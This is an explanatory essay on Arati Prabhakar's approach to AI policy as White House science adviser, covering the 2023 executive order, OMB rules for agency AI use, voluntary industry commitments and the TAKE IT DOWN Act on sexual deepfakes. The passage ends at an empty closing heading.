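# Arati Prabhakar on balancing AI innovation and regulation

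## Who is Arati Prabhakar, and what was her part in US AI policy?

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer and applied physicist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from October 2022 to January 2025 and was President Joe Biden's science and technology adviser. In that role she helped produce Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence ("the 2023 order"), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. She holds that government must manage AI's risks so that the country can gain its benefits. She thinks a president can begin that work under existing law, but that Congress has to do the parts a president cannot.

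### Career

Prabhakar began her career in 1984 as a congressional fellow at the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How does this country do big things?* (2023). Her doctorate was on semiconductor materials, and she later managed semiconductor research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In 1993, at 34, she became head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. She left in 1997 and spent fifteen years in Silicon Valley, working at a materials manufacturer, then at a technology incubator, and then for a decade as a partner in a venture capital firm, according to Harvey's *Her job* (2024). She ran DARPA from 2012 to 2017.

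In October 2025, Prabhakar said that DARPA's favourite word was "risk" and NIST's was "careful", and that she had come to think both essential. *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage from Trump-era research cuts* (Hughes, 2025) also reports that she had worked for a specialty chemicals manufacturer that did no research on how its materials affected people's health. "We counted on the government to do that," she said. She was talking about research funding, but she had reasoned in much the same way about AI companies in August 2023, when she told the Associated Press that operating in a market limits how far they can go, however good their intentions (*White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks...*, Fortune, 2023).

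Prabhakar also became familiar with machine learning early, while at DARPA. About ten years before ChatGPT became a White House concern, her staff were using it to find patterns in cyber intrusions and to sort an Ebola survivor's antibodies for possible treatments. She recalled at a public event in July 2024 that the same techniques were still poor at speech and text at the time (transcript in Brookings, *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness*, 2024). This experience may be why she has often objected when people treat chatbots as the whole of AI.

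### What her office could do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. It also coordinates research policy across dozens of federal agencies, but does not regulate anyone. In a July 2024 interview with The Verge, *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'*, Prabhakar contrasted OSTP with DARPA and NIST, agencies she had run that had budgets and staff to carry out their programmes. Her OSTP role, she said, was "a staff job to the president first and foremost." The office had "a very tiny budget" and about 140 people, almost all on loan from other parts of government, universities or nonprofits. Asked whether she got to fund research projects or tell people to stop things, she said she did not.

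Prabhakar helped the president find people to lead the research agencies. Her teams looked for problems that no single agency covered and took them to the president or to Congress. On AI, OSTP also had one practical job, which was to recruit specialists into government. By August 2023 she had talked with Biden about AI several times. This gave her real influence, but to change a company's conduct she had to persuade the company or someone with legal power over it.

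Prabhakar's successor, Michael Kratsios, wants different policies from hers, but he cannot enact them from OSTP either. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that he went before a House committee in January 2026 to ask Congress to work toward a federal AI standard.

### Four kinds of government instrument

Prabhakar told The Verge that policy can advance in three ways. Agencies can act within their existing laws and budgets, a president can issue an executive order (which must also rest on existing law), or the White House can work with Congress on legislation. The Biden administration also used voluntary promises from companies. Much of the argument about its AI policy depends on the differences between these four approaches.

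| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Everyone its text covers, which can include companies, states and federal agencies | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft for comment | The people and companies that the statute lets the agency regulate | The agency repeals it by a similar procedure, Congress overrides it, or a court strikes it down |
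| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies; companies only where an existing statute allows it | A later president revokes it, Congress overrides it, or a court blocks it |
| Voluntary promise | The company | Nobody, as far as AI law goes | The company stops keeping it |

The instruments often work together. In early 2021, Congress amended the statute governing NIST to require the agency to write a framework for managing AI risk, as ORF America's *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence* describes. Congress asked for a voluntary framework, so companies are free to ignore it.

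Agency rules can bind companies directly. GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025) reports two examples that Prabhakar gave in January 2025, at her last public event in office. Banks that used algorithms to process loan applications now had to explain why they turned an applicant down, and a new regulation from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, made it illegal to defraud people by using AI to impersonate a business or a government agency. Each requirement depends on powers that Congress had given an agency, and a new president cannot cancel such a regulation just by revoking an executive order.

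News coverage has blurred these distinctions. Varanasi (2024), for instance, wrote that Biden "signed sweeping legislation" on AI, but he had signed the 2023 order. Legislation would have needed a majority in both houses of Congress, and a later president could not have undone it alone. Harvey correctly said in May 2024 that making the order's safeguards permanent would take an act of Congress.

### From the ChatGPT demonstration to the revocation

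The administration published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding statement of principles, in October 2022, the month Prabhakar took office. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and she later said that AI had "hijacked" most of her first year.

In March 2023 she showed ChatGPT to Biden. The president had just given Bruce Springsteen, who comes from New Jersey, the National Medal of Arts, so he first asked the chatbot about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware. He and Prabhakar then had it explain the case to a first grader, according to Quartz, citing what Prabhakar told *Wired*. It is easy to overstate the demonstration's influence on the order, which followed about seven months later, because Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris were also meeting AI executives, critics and civil society groups during that time. In *A Conversation with White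 House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024), Prabhakar says that Biden and Harris turned their attention to AI in the spring of 2023.

Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and fifteen had done so by mid-November. In August, a reporter asked Prabhakar when the next measures would come and whether they would be enforceable. She replied that many measures were under consideration and that she had no timeline except "fast". Biden signed the executive order on AI at the end of October.

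The 2023 order consisted mostly of assignments to federal agencies. Prabhakar summarised it two weeks later in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, which published the text as *The Future of AI Governance* (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, 2023). To guard against biological threats, the order called for a framework for screening purchases of synthetic genetic material, and government-funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that followed it. NIST was to develop ways to test whether AI models are safe and do what their makers intend. The Labor Department was to write guidelines on employers' use of AI to monitor workers, and on bias in hiring by federal contractors. Other parts dealt with labelling the government's own content so that the public could recognise it, a pilot programme to give researchers computing power and data, and the recruitment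 drive that OSTP helped to run. The order also required companies to report to the government when they trained a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations (a compute threshold). Prabhakar later pointed out that this was the part about AI models themselves, while much of the rest concerned how people use them.

It is hard to say how much of this was her doing. Harvey credits OSTP with helping to write the order, and Prabhakar called the work "something I'm very proud of", but neither says which provisions came from her office. An order that gives work to so many departments has many authors, so it is safer to describe her as one of its architects and a frequent public advocate for it than as its designer.

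In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance on how agencies may use AI. By then Prabhakar had begun to spend more of her time on AI's benefits. In June she held a conference, "AI Aspirations", on using AI for public purposes such as drug development and weather forecasting. Her term ended on 20 January 2025, the same day President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order.

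Since then she has publicly argued mainly for government research. She became an Executive Fellow in Applied Technology Policy at the University of California, Berkeley, according to UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week's *Bigger, Better Ambitions for AI*. In July 2025 she filed a brief supporting the states that had sued the Trump administration over its freeze on federal funding. That October, at Harvard, she called the administration's cuts "an assault on the public investment in research". She also said that AI's most valuable uses would not "tumble out of companies" working within the market, according to FedScoop's *Ex-OSTP director*. A more recent speaker biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Arati Prabhakar*, describes her as an advocate for science, technology and innovation.

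### How much of this is her own opinion?

Most of what Prabhakar has said about AI policy comes from interviews and speeches she gave as a White House official, when she was speaking for the president. At Carnegie in November 2023, she presented her best-known formula, managing AI's risks in order to seize its benefits, as the goal that Biden and Harris had set. In May 2024 she called it "our job", and at Brookings that July she again described it as the task the president and vice president had set. The wording hardly changed in those eight months, which is equally consistent with her believing it and with her keeping to an agreed message. Other statements are plainly advocacy, such as her claim at Carnegie that the order was the most significant action on AI anywhere in the world.

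Prabhakar sometimes marked an opinion as her own, most clearly when she discussed with The Verge whether government could control AI models directly, in software or in hardware. Her "personal view", she said, was that people would love a simple solution in which someone corrals the core technology. She doubted that it would work, because models are software and hard to contain, and because nearly every application has a good side as well as a bad one. She also admitted ignorance in the same interview. For example, when asked whether governments would end up restricting who may have powerful AI tools, she said she did not know, which no talking point would have required. These remarks deserve more weight than her prepared speeches as evidence of what she thinks.

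Elsewhere in the interview, Prabhakar gave her own view and the president's together. She said the reason for managing AI's risks is to be able to do big things with it, "in my mind, and I think for the president as well".

Her statements since January 2025 are a better guide to her own views, because she no longer speaks for an administration. The fullest is Prabhakar and Ramzanali (2025), *America Needs Better AI Ambitions*, a December essay she wrote with her former chief of staff at OSTP. It begins with managing AI's harms, then argues that government must also pay for and test the uses that companies will not develop alone. Two months earlier, at Harvard, she had said that getting AI's benefits would require "grappling with laws and regulations". So she has kept the main points of her position since leaving office. She is not neutral, though, since her successors revoked the policy she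 had worked on.

Her tone towards the industry has changed more than her argument. In August 2023 she began an answer about the companies' promises by saying how fortunate it was that so many of the leading AI companies were American. In the 2025 essay she and Ramzanali write of companies "racing ahead" while policymakers fail to counter a "blitzkrieg of tech accelerationism". Perhaps two more years of watching the companies hardened her view. She may also have thought something like this all along, but been unable to say so while she was an official who needed the companies' cooperation.

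## How did she think government could limit AI's risks without losing its benefits?

Prabhakar thought that people will not make full use of AI until they have good reason to trust it, and that testing and rules can give them that reason. If she was right, good rules burden society less than they seem to, because they bring some of AI's benefits sooner. Her opponents thought the burdens of regulation were certain but the gain in trust was speculative.

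### From trust to use

She started from the view that people have always used powerful technologies for both good and ill. She told Harvey in May 2024 that technology itself is "value-neutral" and that "we humans are the ones who have values." At Carnegie she said that biologists can use AI to design cures, but someone else can use it to design a pathogen worse than any in nature. She also said that a lender can use AI to process applications faster and, with the same software, build discrimination into its decisions.

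At *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, an Aspen Security Forum panel in July 2023, she sorted AI's risks into four groups: risks to truth and trust in democracy, to safety and security, to privacy and civil rights, and to jobs. In her speech at Carnegie that November, she called harms "catastrophic" even if they unfolded at very different speeds. An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could do its damage in weeks, while distorted information might take years to undermine the idea of truth. Bias in hiring and lending would play out over lifetimes, according to Cuéllar and Prabhakar. The range of these risks explains why she never proposed a single rule for AI, since no one rule could deal with both biological weapons and mortgage decisions. People who worry mainly about extreme events may still find the list too broad to be useful.

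In July 2023, Prabhakar told a technology conference in Utah that AI would reach its full power only once people came to trust it, according to Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages*. She said regulation was "sort of like having brakes on a car" and that a well-designed rule "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control." Similarly, a hospital that cannot check whether a diagnostic model works will either not use it or use it only for trivial tasks.

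She used a second comparison, with medicines, to explain how people could come to trust systems that nobody fully understands. In an August 2023 interview, which Fortune published, the Associated Press asked her whether it was realistic to demand that AI models be explainable. She replied that the models were "black box in nature", but that most risks people live with come from things they cannot explain. She took a medicine every day without being able to predict exactly what it would do in her cells. Before clinical trials, she said, someone could sell a powder that might cure or kill the buyer. A trial shows whether a drug helps enough people, and harms few enough, to be worth prescribing, even if it doesn't explain how the drug works.

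At Carnegie she said that AI was still in the period before clinical trials. Developers had built guardrails into their models, but users had broken many of them within days or weeks of release, and work on testing had made "only the barest beginning". She had already said at Aspen that no tools existed to establish whether a model was safe and effective. When the moderator asked whether that meant the models were by definition not safe and effective, she said that nobody knew, "and that's a bad place to be".

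### Safe enough for what?

Prabhakar refined the medical comparison in June 2024, telling Hendrix that clinical trials are not perfect but let doctors work out when a drug is safe and effective enough for people with a given disease. In the same way, a model has to be safe, effective and trustworthy enough for its specific use. She contrasted giving medical advice with coming up with new forms of poetry. A model that invents one fact in fifty might be useful for writing poetry but dangerous for giving medical advice.

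A practical advantage of this standard is that regulators who already know the field can do much of the work. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made a case similar to hers on the Aspen panel. He said that one standard for every purpose would be very hard to write, whereas governments had long experience of regulating health care, finance and transport.

The comparison with medicines is weaker for general-purpose models. A regulator approves a drug for a stated condition, but the same chatbot may write poems and answer questions about chemotherapy. Prabhakar also said at Aspen that an AI system should be safe and effective before release, whether its maker published it as open source or kept it behind an interface. A developer who publishes a model cannot know everything people will do with it, so asking whether it is "safe enough for this use" does not settle whether to publish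 it. She did not resolve this difficulty. In 2024 she put more weight on regulating uses, partly because she doubted that anyone could control the models themselves.

The tests were not ready either. In red teaming, a common method, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In her July 2024 interview with The Verge, she said that the best current practices were "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge", and that better ones would take deep research. Her argument therefore relied on evidence that government and industry were still learning to produce. A badly designed test could even lead people to trust a model they shouldn't.

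### The case against slowing down

To comply with rules, a company has to pay for tests and lawyers, and may have to delay a product while it waits for an answer. A large company can spread those costs over many customers, so a rule meant to restrain the biggest AI developers may protect them from smaller rivals. The public also goes without any benefits of the product during the delay.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this last point furthest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". His language is extreme, but the argument behind it is serious. The victims of a harmful drug and their families know to blame the regulator that approved it, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug that a regulator has delayed usually never learn that it could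 have saved them. Officials hear much more from the first group and so have a reason to be too cautious.

Others worried about China. Popli (2024), in *U.S. Government Needs to 'Get It Right' on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Michael Allen, a former National Security Council official under President George W. Bush, raised the subject at a panel that April. Allen said that anyone considering regulation had to ask how the United States would stay at the forefront, because its adversaries would keep advancing. Three months later, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the 2023 order, saying that it "hinders AI Innovation", but did not specify which provisions did so. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, so the criticism applies to only part of it.

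On China, Prabhakar said at Carnegie that American leadership in the world required leadership in AI, which meant "getting it right at home" and working with allies. She also thought the contest depended heavily on public research. She told The Verge that Congress had just cut federal research and development while China was raising its own spending by 10 percent. Her point about research is fair, but it does not answer Allen's question, because a country could fund research generously and still be slowed by a bad rule.

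The Verge's interviewer also put to her the companies' case that they were America's champions against China and should be left alone. She said that she was not really hearing this and that, "astonishingly", the industry spent a lot of its time saying, "Please do regulate us." Some prominent executives did say this, but it is weak evidence that regulation would do no harm, because an established company may welcome rules that its rivals can less easily afford. Such requests can also be short-lived. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Two years later, according to a Fortune headline, he was urging lawmakers against regulations that could "slow down" the country in its race with China. Prabhakar did not take the companies' requests entirely at face value, and told The Verge that there was "a lot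 to sort out".

She came closest to Andreessen's concern when The Verge asked whether governments might restrict who can have powerful AI tools. Even if a restriction worked, she said, "no action comes without a cost", and she wondered whether it would slow the design of breakthrough drugs. A month earlier she had told Hendrix that she did not see a choice between keeping American values and innovating, and that she wanted to pursue the risks and the opportunities "equally aggressively". Her answer to The Verge is better because she acknowledged that some restrictions sacrifice benefits and that someone has to weigh the loss.

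### How good is the comparison with brakes?

Prabhakar compares only well-designed rules to brakes. That condition matters because drivers choose when to brake and can speed up again as soon as they lift their foot, while a regulation may apply in the wrong place or stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. If a company has to file a long report that nobody reads, it pays for the work without making its customers any more confident.

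Prabhakar's position has a better argument behind it, which she did not spell out. One company's dangerous AI product can make customers wary of every other company's, but the company that released it bears only some of that loss. Each company therefore has too little reason to spend money on safety, even when the industry would gain from it. A common rule can correct this if it gives buyers assurance they could not get on their own.

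Good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen. They studied France, where many labour regulations begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Firms just below that threshold may have less reason to innovate, since a successful invention might push them over it. The economists found that the share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees, and that those firms also responded less to growth in demand for their products. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the regulations reduced innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss was in incremental improvements, not radical inventions.

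The study shows that regulation can reduce innovation even when it is not aimed at any technology, so the brakes comparison does not always hold. It also suggests that a rule with a sharp cut-off can change how firms behave near the cut-off. But French labour rules give customers no information about whether a product is safe, so the study could not measure the benefit Prabhakar expected from AI rules, and its 5.4 percent figure does not apply to AI.

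Drug regulation is a closer comparison, but it supports her argument less well. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers have pointed out that the decline began before the law and also occurred in other countries, so the law probably explains only part of it. Clinical trials have been useful, but they have also been slow and expensive. Prabhakar's comparison supports testing AI before risky uses, but it does not show that testing would speed AI up overall.

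### Government as regulator and user

At Carnegie, Prabhakar described two "fundamental responsibilities" of government: to contain AI's risks, and to use AI "in powerful and responsible ways for all public missions". She thought the second went beyond making offices more efficient. She told The Verge that markets would produce many good applications, but private investment would not take care of weather forecasting or children's education, which remained the government's job. In 2023, she told Issues in Science and Technology that the country's great achievements happen when the public and private sectors each play their part and "ratchet up together".

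Both duties apply when the government uses AI. An agency can deny someone a benefit or detain them at a border, and the person usually cannot choose another agency. At the panel that Popli covered, Shalanda Young, who directed OMB, asked, "If we don't get this right, how can we keep trust in the government?"

OMB's rules for agencies were the administration's most detailed attempt to limit AI's risks while keeping its benefits. OMB (2023) published a draft in November 2023, and Prabhakar described at Carnegie how it would work. If an agency wanted to use AI to help decide who could get help from a social safety net programme, it would first have to address algorithmic discrimination and give people a way to appeal.

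OMB published the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024. It applied Prabhakar's standard of "safe enough for a given use" by setting its strictest requirements for AI that affected the public's rights or safety. OMB presumed that this group included uses such as election infrastructure, autonomous vehicles, medicine and biometric identification, according to IAPP's *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*. An agency using AI to draft routine emails had much less to do.

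Before using AI from the stricter group, an agency had to complete an impact assessment. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, the agency had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, identify the risks and any extra measures against them, and evaluate the quality of the data behind the system. It also had to test whether the system worked under real conditions. If the expected benefits still did not outweigh the risks after the agency had tried to reduce them, it was not supposed to use the system.

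Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place. According to JD Supra, after that they had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless they could show that stopping would increase risks to safety or rights or create an unacceptable impediment. An agency might reasonably need this exception if, for instance, turning off a system would make air traffic less safe, but the agency arguing for the exception would be the same one that wanted to keep the system.

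Another large gap was that the guidance did not cover AI used as part of a national security system. In its reply to public comments on the draft, OMB (2024) acknowledged concerns that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial security purpose. Commenters feared this would shield AI used in law enforcement and immigration, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

These rules and the government's budget could supplement regulation of companies but could not replace it. The government is a very large customer, and a supplier that has to test a product for a federal agency may well sell the tested version to everyone. However, a company that does not want federal contracts can ignore the terms, and the conditions an agency sets for itself do not bind a landlord or employer using AI. Buying power therefore cannot protect someone whom a private company has harmed with a product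 that no agency bought.

### What replaced the guidance

Trump's OMB replaced the guidance in April 2025 with a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. It merges the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and drops the separate duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

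Although the administration had campaigned against the 2023 order, it kept much of the procedure. Agencies still have to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The new rules gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. The rules presume that systems used to decide access to important government benefits are high-impact, so the agency in Prabhakar's example would still have to do most of what she described, apart from the specific work on discrimination.

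The Trump administration has also used federal buying power to influence AI models. In December 2025, OMB told agencies that their contracts for large language models must require the models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A new president can use the same buying power for quite different ends, which is another reason not to treat it as a substitute for legislation.

### Computing power, staff and public uses

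Rules alone could not fulfil Prabhakar's second duty. University researchers often lack the means to work on advanced AI. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation launched the order's pilot programme for them, the National AI Research Resource, with contributions from other agencies and companies. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed the resource. At Carnegie, Prabhakar mentioned two related efforts: 25 AI research institutes that the foundation had already launched, and a DARPA competition to find software vulnerabilities using AI, with up to $20 million in prizes.

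Prabhakar told Hendrix that she was "particularly passionate" about the order's recruitment drive. The White House asked people with all kinds of backgrounds to apply through a government website, and she was delighted by the number of strong résumés. In July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 hires, a small number for a civilian workforce of over two million, though a few people who can tell a good system from a bad one may save an agency from an expensive mistake. She expected the recruitment to continue indefinitely, because agencies would have to make it part of their ordinary hiring.

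Her "AI Aspirations" conference set out seven goals. The head of the Energy Department's advanced research agency discussed improving the electricity grid, and Young talked about making Medicare, student loans and disaster relief easier to deal with. Prabhakar stressed that chatbots would not be enough for many of these purposes. Weather forecasters, for example, need models trained on sensor readings, and medical researchers need models trained on biological and clinical data.

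Hendrix raised an objection from an advocate for National Nurses United, a nurses' union, who had complained about the "rhetoric of abundance", meaning talk of how AI would cure cancer. The advocate said nurses' experience in hospitals was different, and described AI reducing their work to ticking boxes on a screen. Prabhakar agreed that some employers were using AI to watch their workers in ways that "dehumanize jobs". She said technology could help people do more and earn more, but that this would not happen automatically, and workers would have to take part in deciding how employers used it.

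## What could a president do without Congress, and what did she ask Congress to do?

Prabhakar described three routes to policy to The Verge, which were agency action, executive orders and legislation. She said the administration often started with the first two and expanded from there. Both are limited by existing law. For example, the 2023 executive order gave little direct help to a nurse whose private hospital used AI to monitor her work, because the Labor Department could only advise the hospital. To go further, the administration needed legislation, which it could not pass alone.

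### Enforcing the laws that already existed

Prabhakar thought that existing laws covered much of what people feared from AI. "Turns out it's illegal to commit fraud!" she told Steven Levy of *Wired* in the first half of 2024, in an interview that Ben's Bites republished. Laws against discrimination in lending and hiring also still applied. A company could use AI, she said, but "it doesn't get you off the hook". Cuéllar and Prabhakar write that four federal enforcement agencies gave businesses the same warning in April 2023.

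Prabhakar told The Verge that the difficulty was enforcement, because AI made it harder for agencies to keep up with the scale of wrongdoing. A scammer with a chatbot can hold thousands of convincing conversations at once, but the number of investigators does not grow to match. A president can tell agencies to prioritize these cases, but only Congress can fund more staff.

A president can also tell agencies to give low priority to enforcing a law. In April 2025 Trump did this with disparate-impact rules, which forbid practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, even unintentionally. Bias in a lending model is often of this kind, since few lenders intend it. The statutes stayed in force, but they protect people less when enforcing them is a low priority.

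Copyright was Prabhakar's best example of a question that existing law did not settle. AI developers had trained models on books, songs and images without asking the owners. They argued that this was fair use, which allows some uses of a work without permission. When The Verge asked whether the administration had a position, she said, "Not that I'm aware of," and left the matter to the courts. An executive order could not have changed copyright law. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, for different reasons, that training particular language models on books was fair use. One of them also held that building a library of pirated books was not.

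She cared about the answer partly because drug companies hold clinical data that could help a shared model find better drugs. She doubted they would pool it until they agreed how to pay one another for its use.

### The promises of 2023

The administration asked companies for voluntary commitments where it could not compel them. In July 2023 the companies promised to test new models before release, using both outside experts and their own staff. They also promised to protect the models from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Several of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

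The following month, O'Brien asked Prabhakar in *Adviser Calls For AI Safeguards* which of the promises had been hardest to get. She did not name one, but said that market realities were "by definition, a constraint" and that the executive branch and Congress had to meet their own responsibilities. A company that spends six months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, unless the law requires both to test.

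Later evidence supports her. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average company earned only about half the available points, and scores were especially poor on protecting models from theft. A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, since it may have good reasons to keep its security measures private, but it does mean that outsiders could not check. A company that breaks a specific public promise may face a claim that it deceived consumers, but several of these promises were so loose that a breach would be hard to prove.

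### Sexual deepfakes

Prabhakar's work on sexual deepfakes is the clearest example of her using voluntary promises while she waited for a law. Sexual deepfakes are realistic sexual images of real people, made or altered without their consent. O'Brien and Ortutay (2024), in *The White House is pleading with Big Tech*, quote her as saying that everyone had speculated about where generative AI would first do real harm, and "I think we have the answer." The victims were mostly women and girls. She told The Verge that this was a "today problem", unlike the future disasters that dominated much of the debate, because image generators were already good enough to ruin someone's life.

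Federal law already gave children some protection. Making or possessing sexual images of them was a crime even if the images were fake, and in May 2024 prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man who they said had made thousands with an AI image generator. Adults had less protection. Prabhakar oversimplified when she told The Verge that "this kind of online degradation" was illegal too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), victims had been able to sue in federal court since 2022 over intimate images shared without their consent. But the statute did not mention AI-generated images, and whether it covered them was unsettled. Some states had clearer laws. A president could not create a new federal crime by executive order.

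On 23 May 2024, Prabhakar and Jennifer Klein, director of the White House Gender Policy Council, appealed to companies and to Congress. In *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Prabhakar and Klein (2024) suggested that payment companies restrict payment services for sites and apps whose main business was this kind of abuse. They also suggested that cloud providers and app stores act against services marketed for making abusive images, that developers of phone software better protect pictures stored on a device, and that platforms join services that help victims get images removed.

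Prabhakar gave two reasons for going to the companies. The first was that they could act at once, whereas legislation, she told The Verge, was "not going to happen overnight". The second was that she saw no single place to stop the images. When asked whether government should restrict Adobe, Nvidia or Apple, she replied that each part of the system could make the abuse a little harder. Some payment companies already had terms forbidding such business and only needed to enforce them. This is a sensible way to deal with a website that exists to make money, but it does much less about a teenager who runs a free model at home and sends the result to classmates.

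Klein told O'Brien and Ortutay that voluntary promises did not change "the underlying need for Congress to take action". Prabhakar made the same point to Hendrix in June, saying the White House would keep "pound[ing] the table" for legislation. She was also delighted by the industry's early response.

In September the White House (2024) announced what companies had done or promised. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to testing their models to keep them from producing abusive images, and to removing nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". The payment services Cash App and Square were restricting payments to companies that produced or published abusive images. GitHub, which hosts software, banned the sharing of tools designed to make such images. Microsoft began a pilot to remove from its search results copies of images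 that victims had reported.

The response was real but uneven. Some items, such as Meta's ban on promoting "nudify" services, described existing practice. The announcement included no new app store rules and no new protections built into phones, although the May appeal had mentioned both. The 19th (2024) called cutting off payments an effective way to spur action, but the list did not include the big card networks. Voluntary schemes often most need the companies that are least willing to act. X, where fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread that January, did not take part, as Tech.co's *X Absent as Big Tech & Biden Look to End Sexually Violent Imagery Online* noted.

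Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) the next spring, with a House vote of 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-generated intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it. There are exceptions, including for matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor and the publisher intended to humiliate the child or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish such an image can also be a crime.

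Platforms that mainly host users' posts had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC (2026) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, after its chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including X. A platform that breaks the law may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

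The Act does not make it a crime to create a deepfake and keep it private, nor does it require payment companies or app stores to do what Prabhakar and Klein had suggested. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the criminal provisions mention "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", so a platform could argue that it need not remove AI-generated images. The service thought a court could read the text either way. Critics worry that platforms will remove lawful images to be safe and that the people who posted them will have no way to appeal.

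Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the law, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, so Prabhakar should not be credited with it. But the Act made publication a federal crime and bound platforms that had made no promises, which her appeal to companies could not do.

### What else she wanted from Congress

Prabhakar made most of her requests in 2024, and some were much vaguer than others.

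| Subject | What she asked for | How specific the request was |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Stronger legal protection and resources for victims, building on a 2022 law | Named the harm and an earlier law, but no new offence, penalty or sum |
| Privacy | A law protecting people's data | Explained one benefit, but named no bill or provisions |
| Children | Legislation to protect them online | Gave little beyond the aim |
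| Other AI harms | "Broader legislation on AI risks and harms" | Did not say what it should require or who should enforce it |
| Computing and data for researchers | Something like $3 billion of resources through the National Science Foundation | Gave an amount and an agency, and supported a proposal already before Congress |
| Testing AI models | Much more money for NIST | Named the agency and the purpose, but no amount |

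Prabhakar thought a privacy law would slow the spread of bad information. She told The Verge that people worried a great deal about AI producing false information, but less about the older kind of AI that decides what appears in a person's feed. Those systems collect data about people to predict what will hold their attention, and a privacy law could limit that data. This approach would also avoid having the government decide which statements are false, which would raise serious free speech problems. But it would only partly work, because a platform can promote a sensational story just by counting clicks.

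On election deepfakes, she referred the interviewer to Klobuchar, who had written a bill. Her caution is understandable, since endorsing particular clauses could have complicated the White House's talks with both parties. Still, "broader legislation" gave Congress very little to vote on. She did not publicly make the hard choices: which AI systems to cover, what their makers would have to do, and whether states could go further.

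### A rival request

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, also wanted Congress to act. In *White House Overreach on AI*, Thierer (2024) told a House subcommittee in March that the order was "no substitute" for a national framework. He pointed out that another president could change it "with the stroke of a pen", and Trump revoked it ten months later.

Thierer wanted a much lighter law than Prabhakar did. He asked Congress to rely on flexible standards and existing agencies, to override conflicting state and local AI laws, and to let developers launch products without first proving them safe. He objected that the order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law for encouraging production, to regulate AI. He also thought agencies could use the order's open-ended language on algorithmic discrimination to build a new regulatory system that Congress had never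 authorised.

Prabhakar and Thierer both preferred to regulate how people use AI, and both thought existing agencies could do a lot. Thierer was more practical about Congress. He advised it to pass separate bills on subjects such as privacy and driverless cars, because one enormous bill would probably fail. The Take It Down Act, a short law about a single harm, fits his advice.

His claim that the order could undermine a national framework is less convincing, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law before the order and still had not passed one ten months after Trump revoked it. If agencies had built up rules, Congress might have felt less need to act or found the rules hard to undo, but disagreement over what the law should say seems to have been the bigger obstacle.

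### What ended with the order

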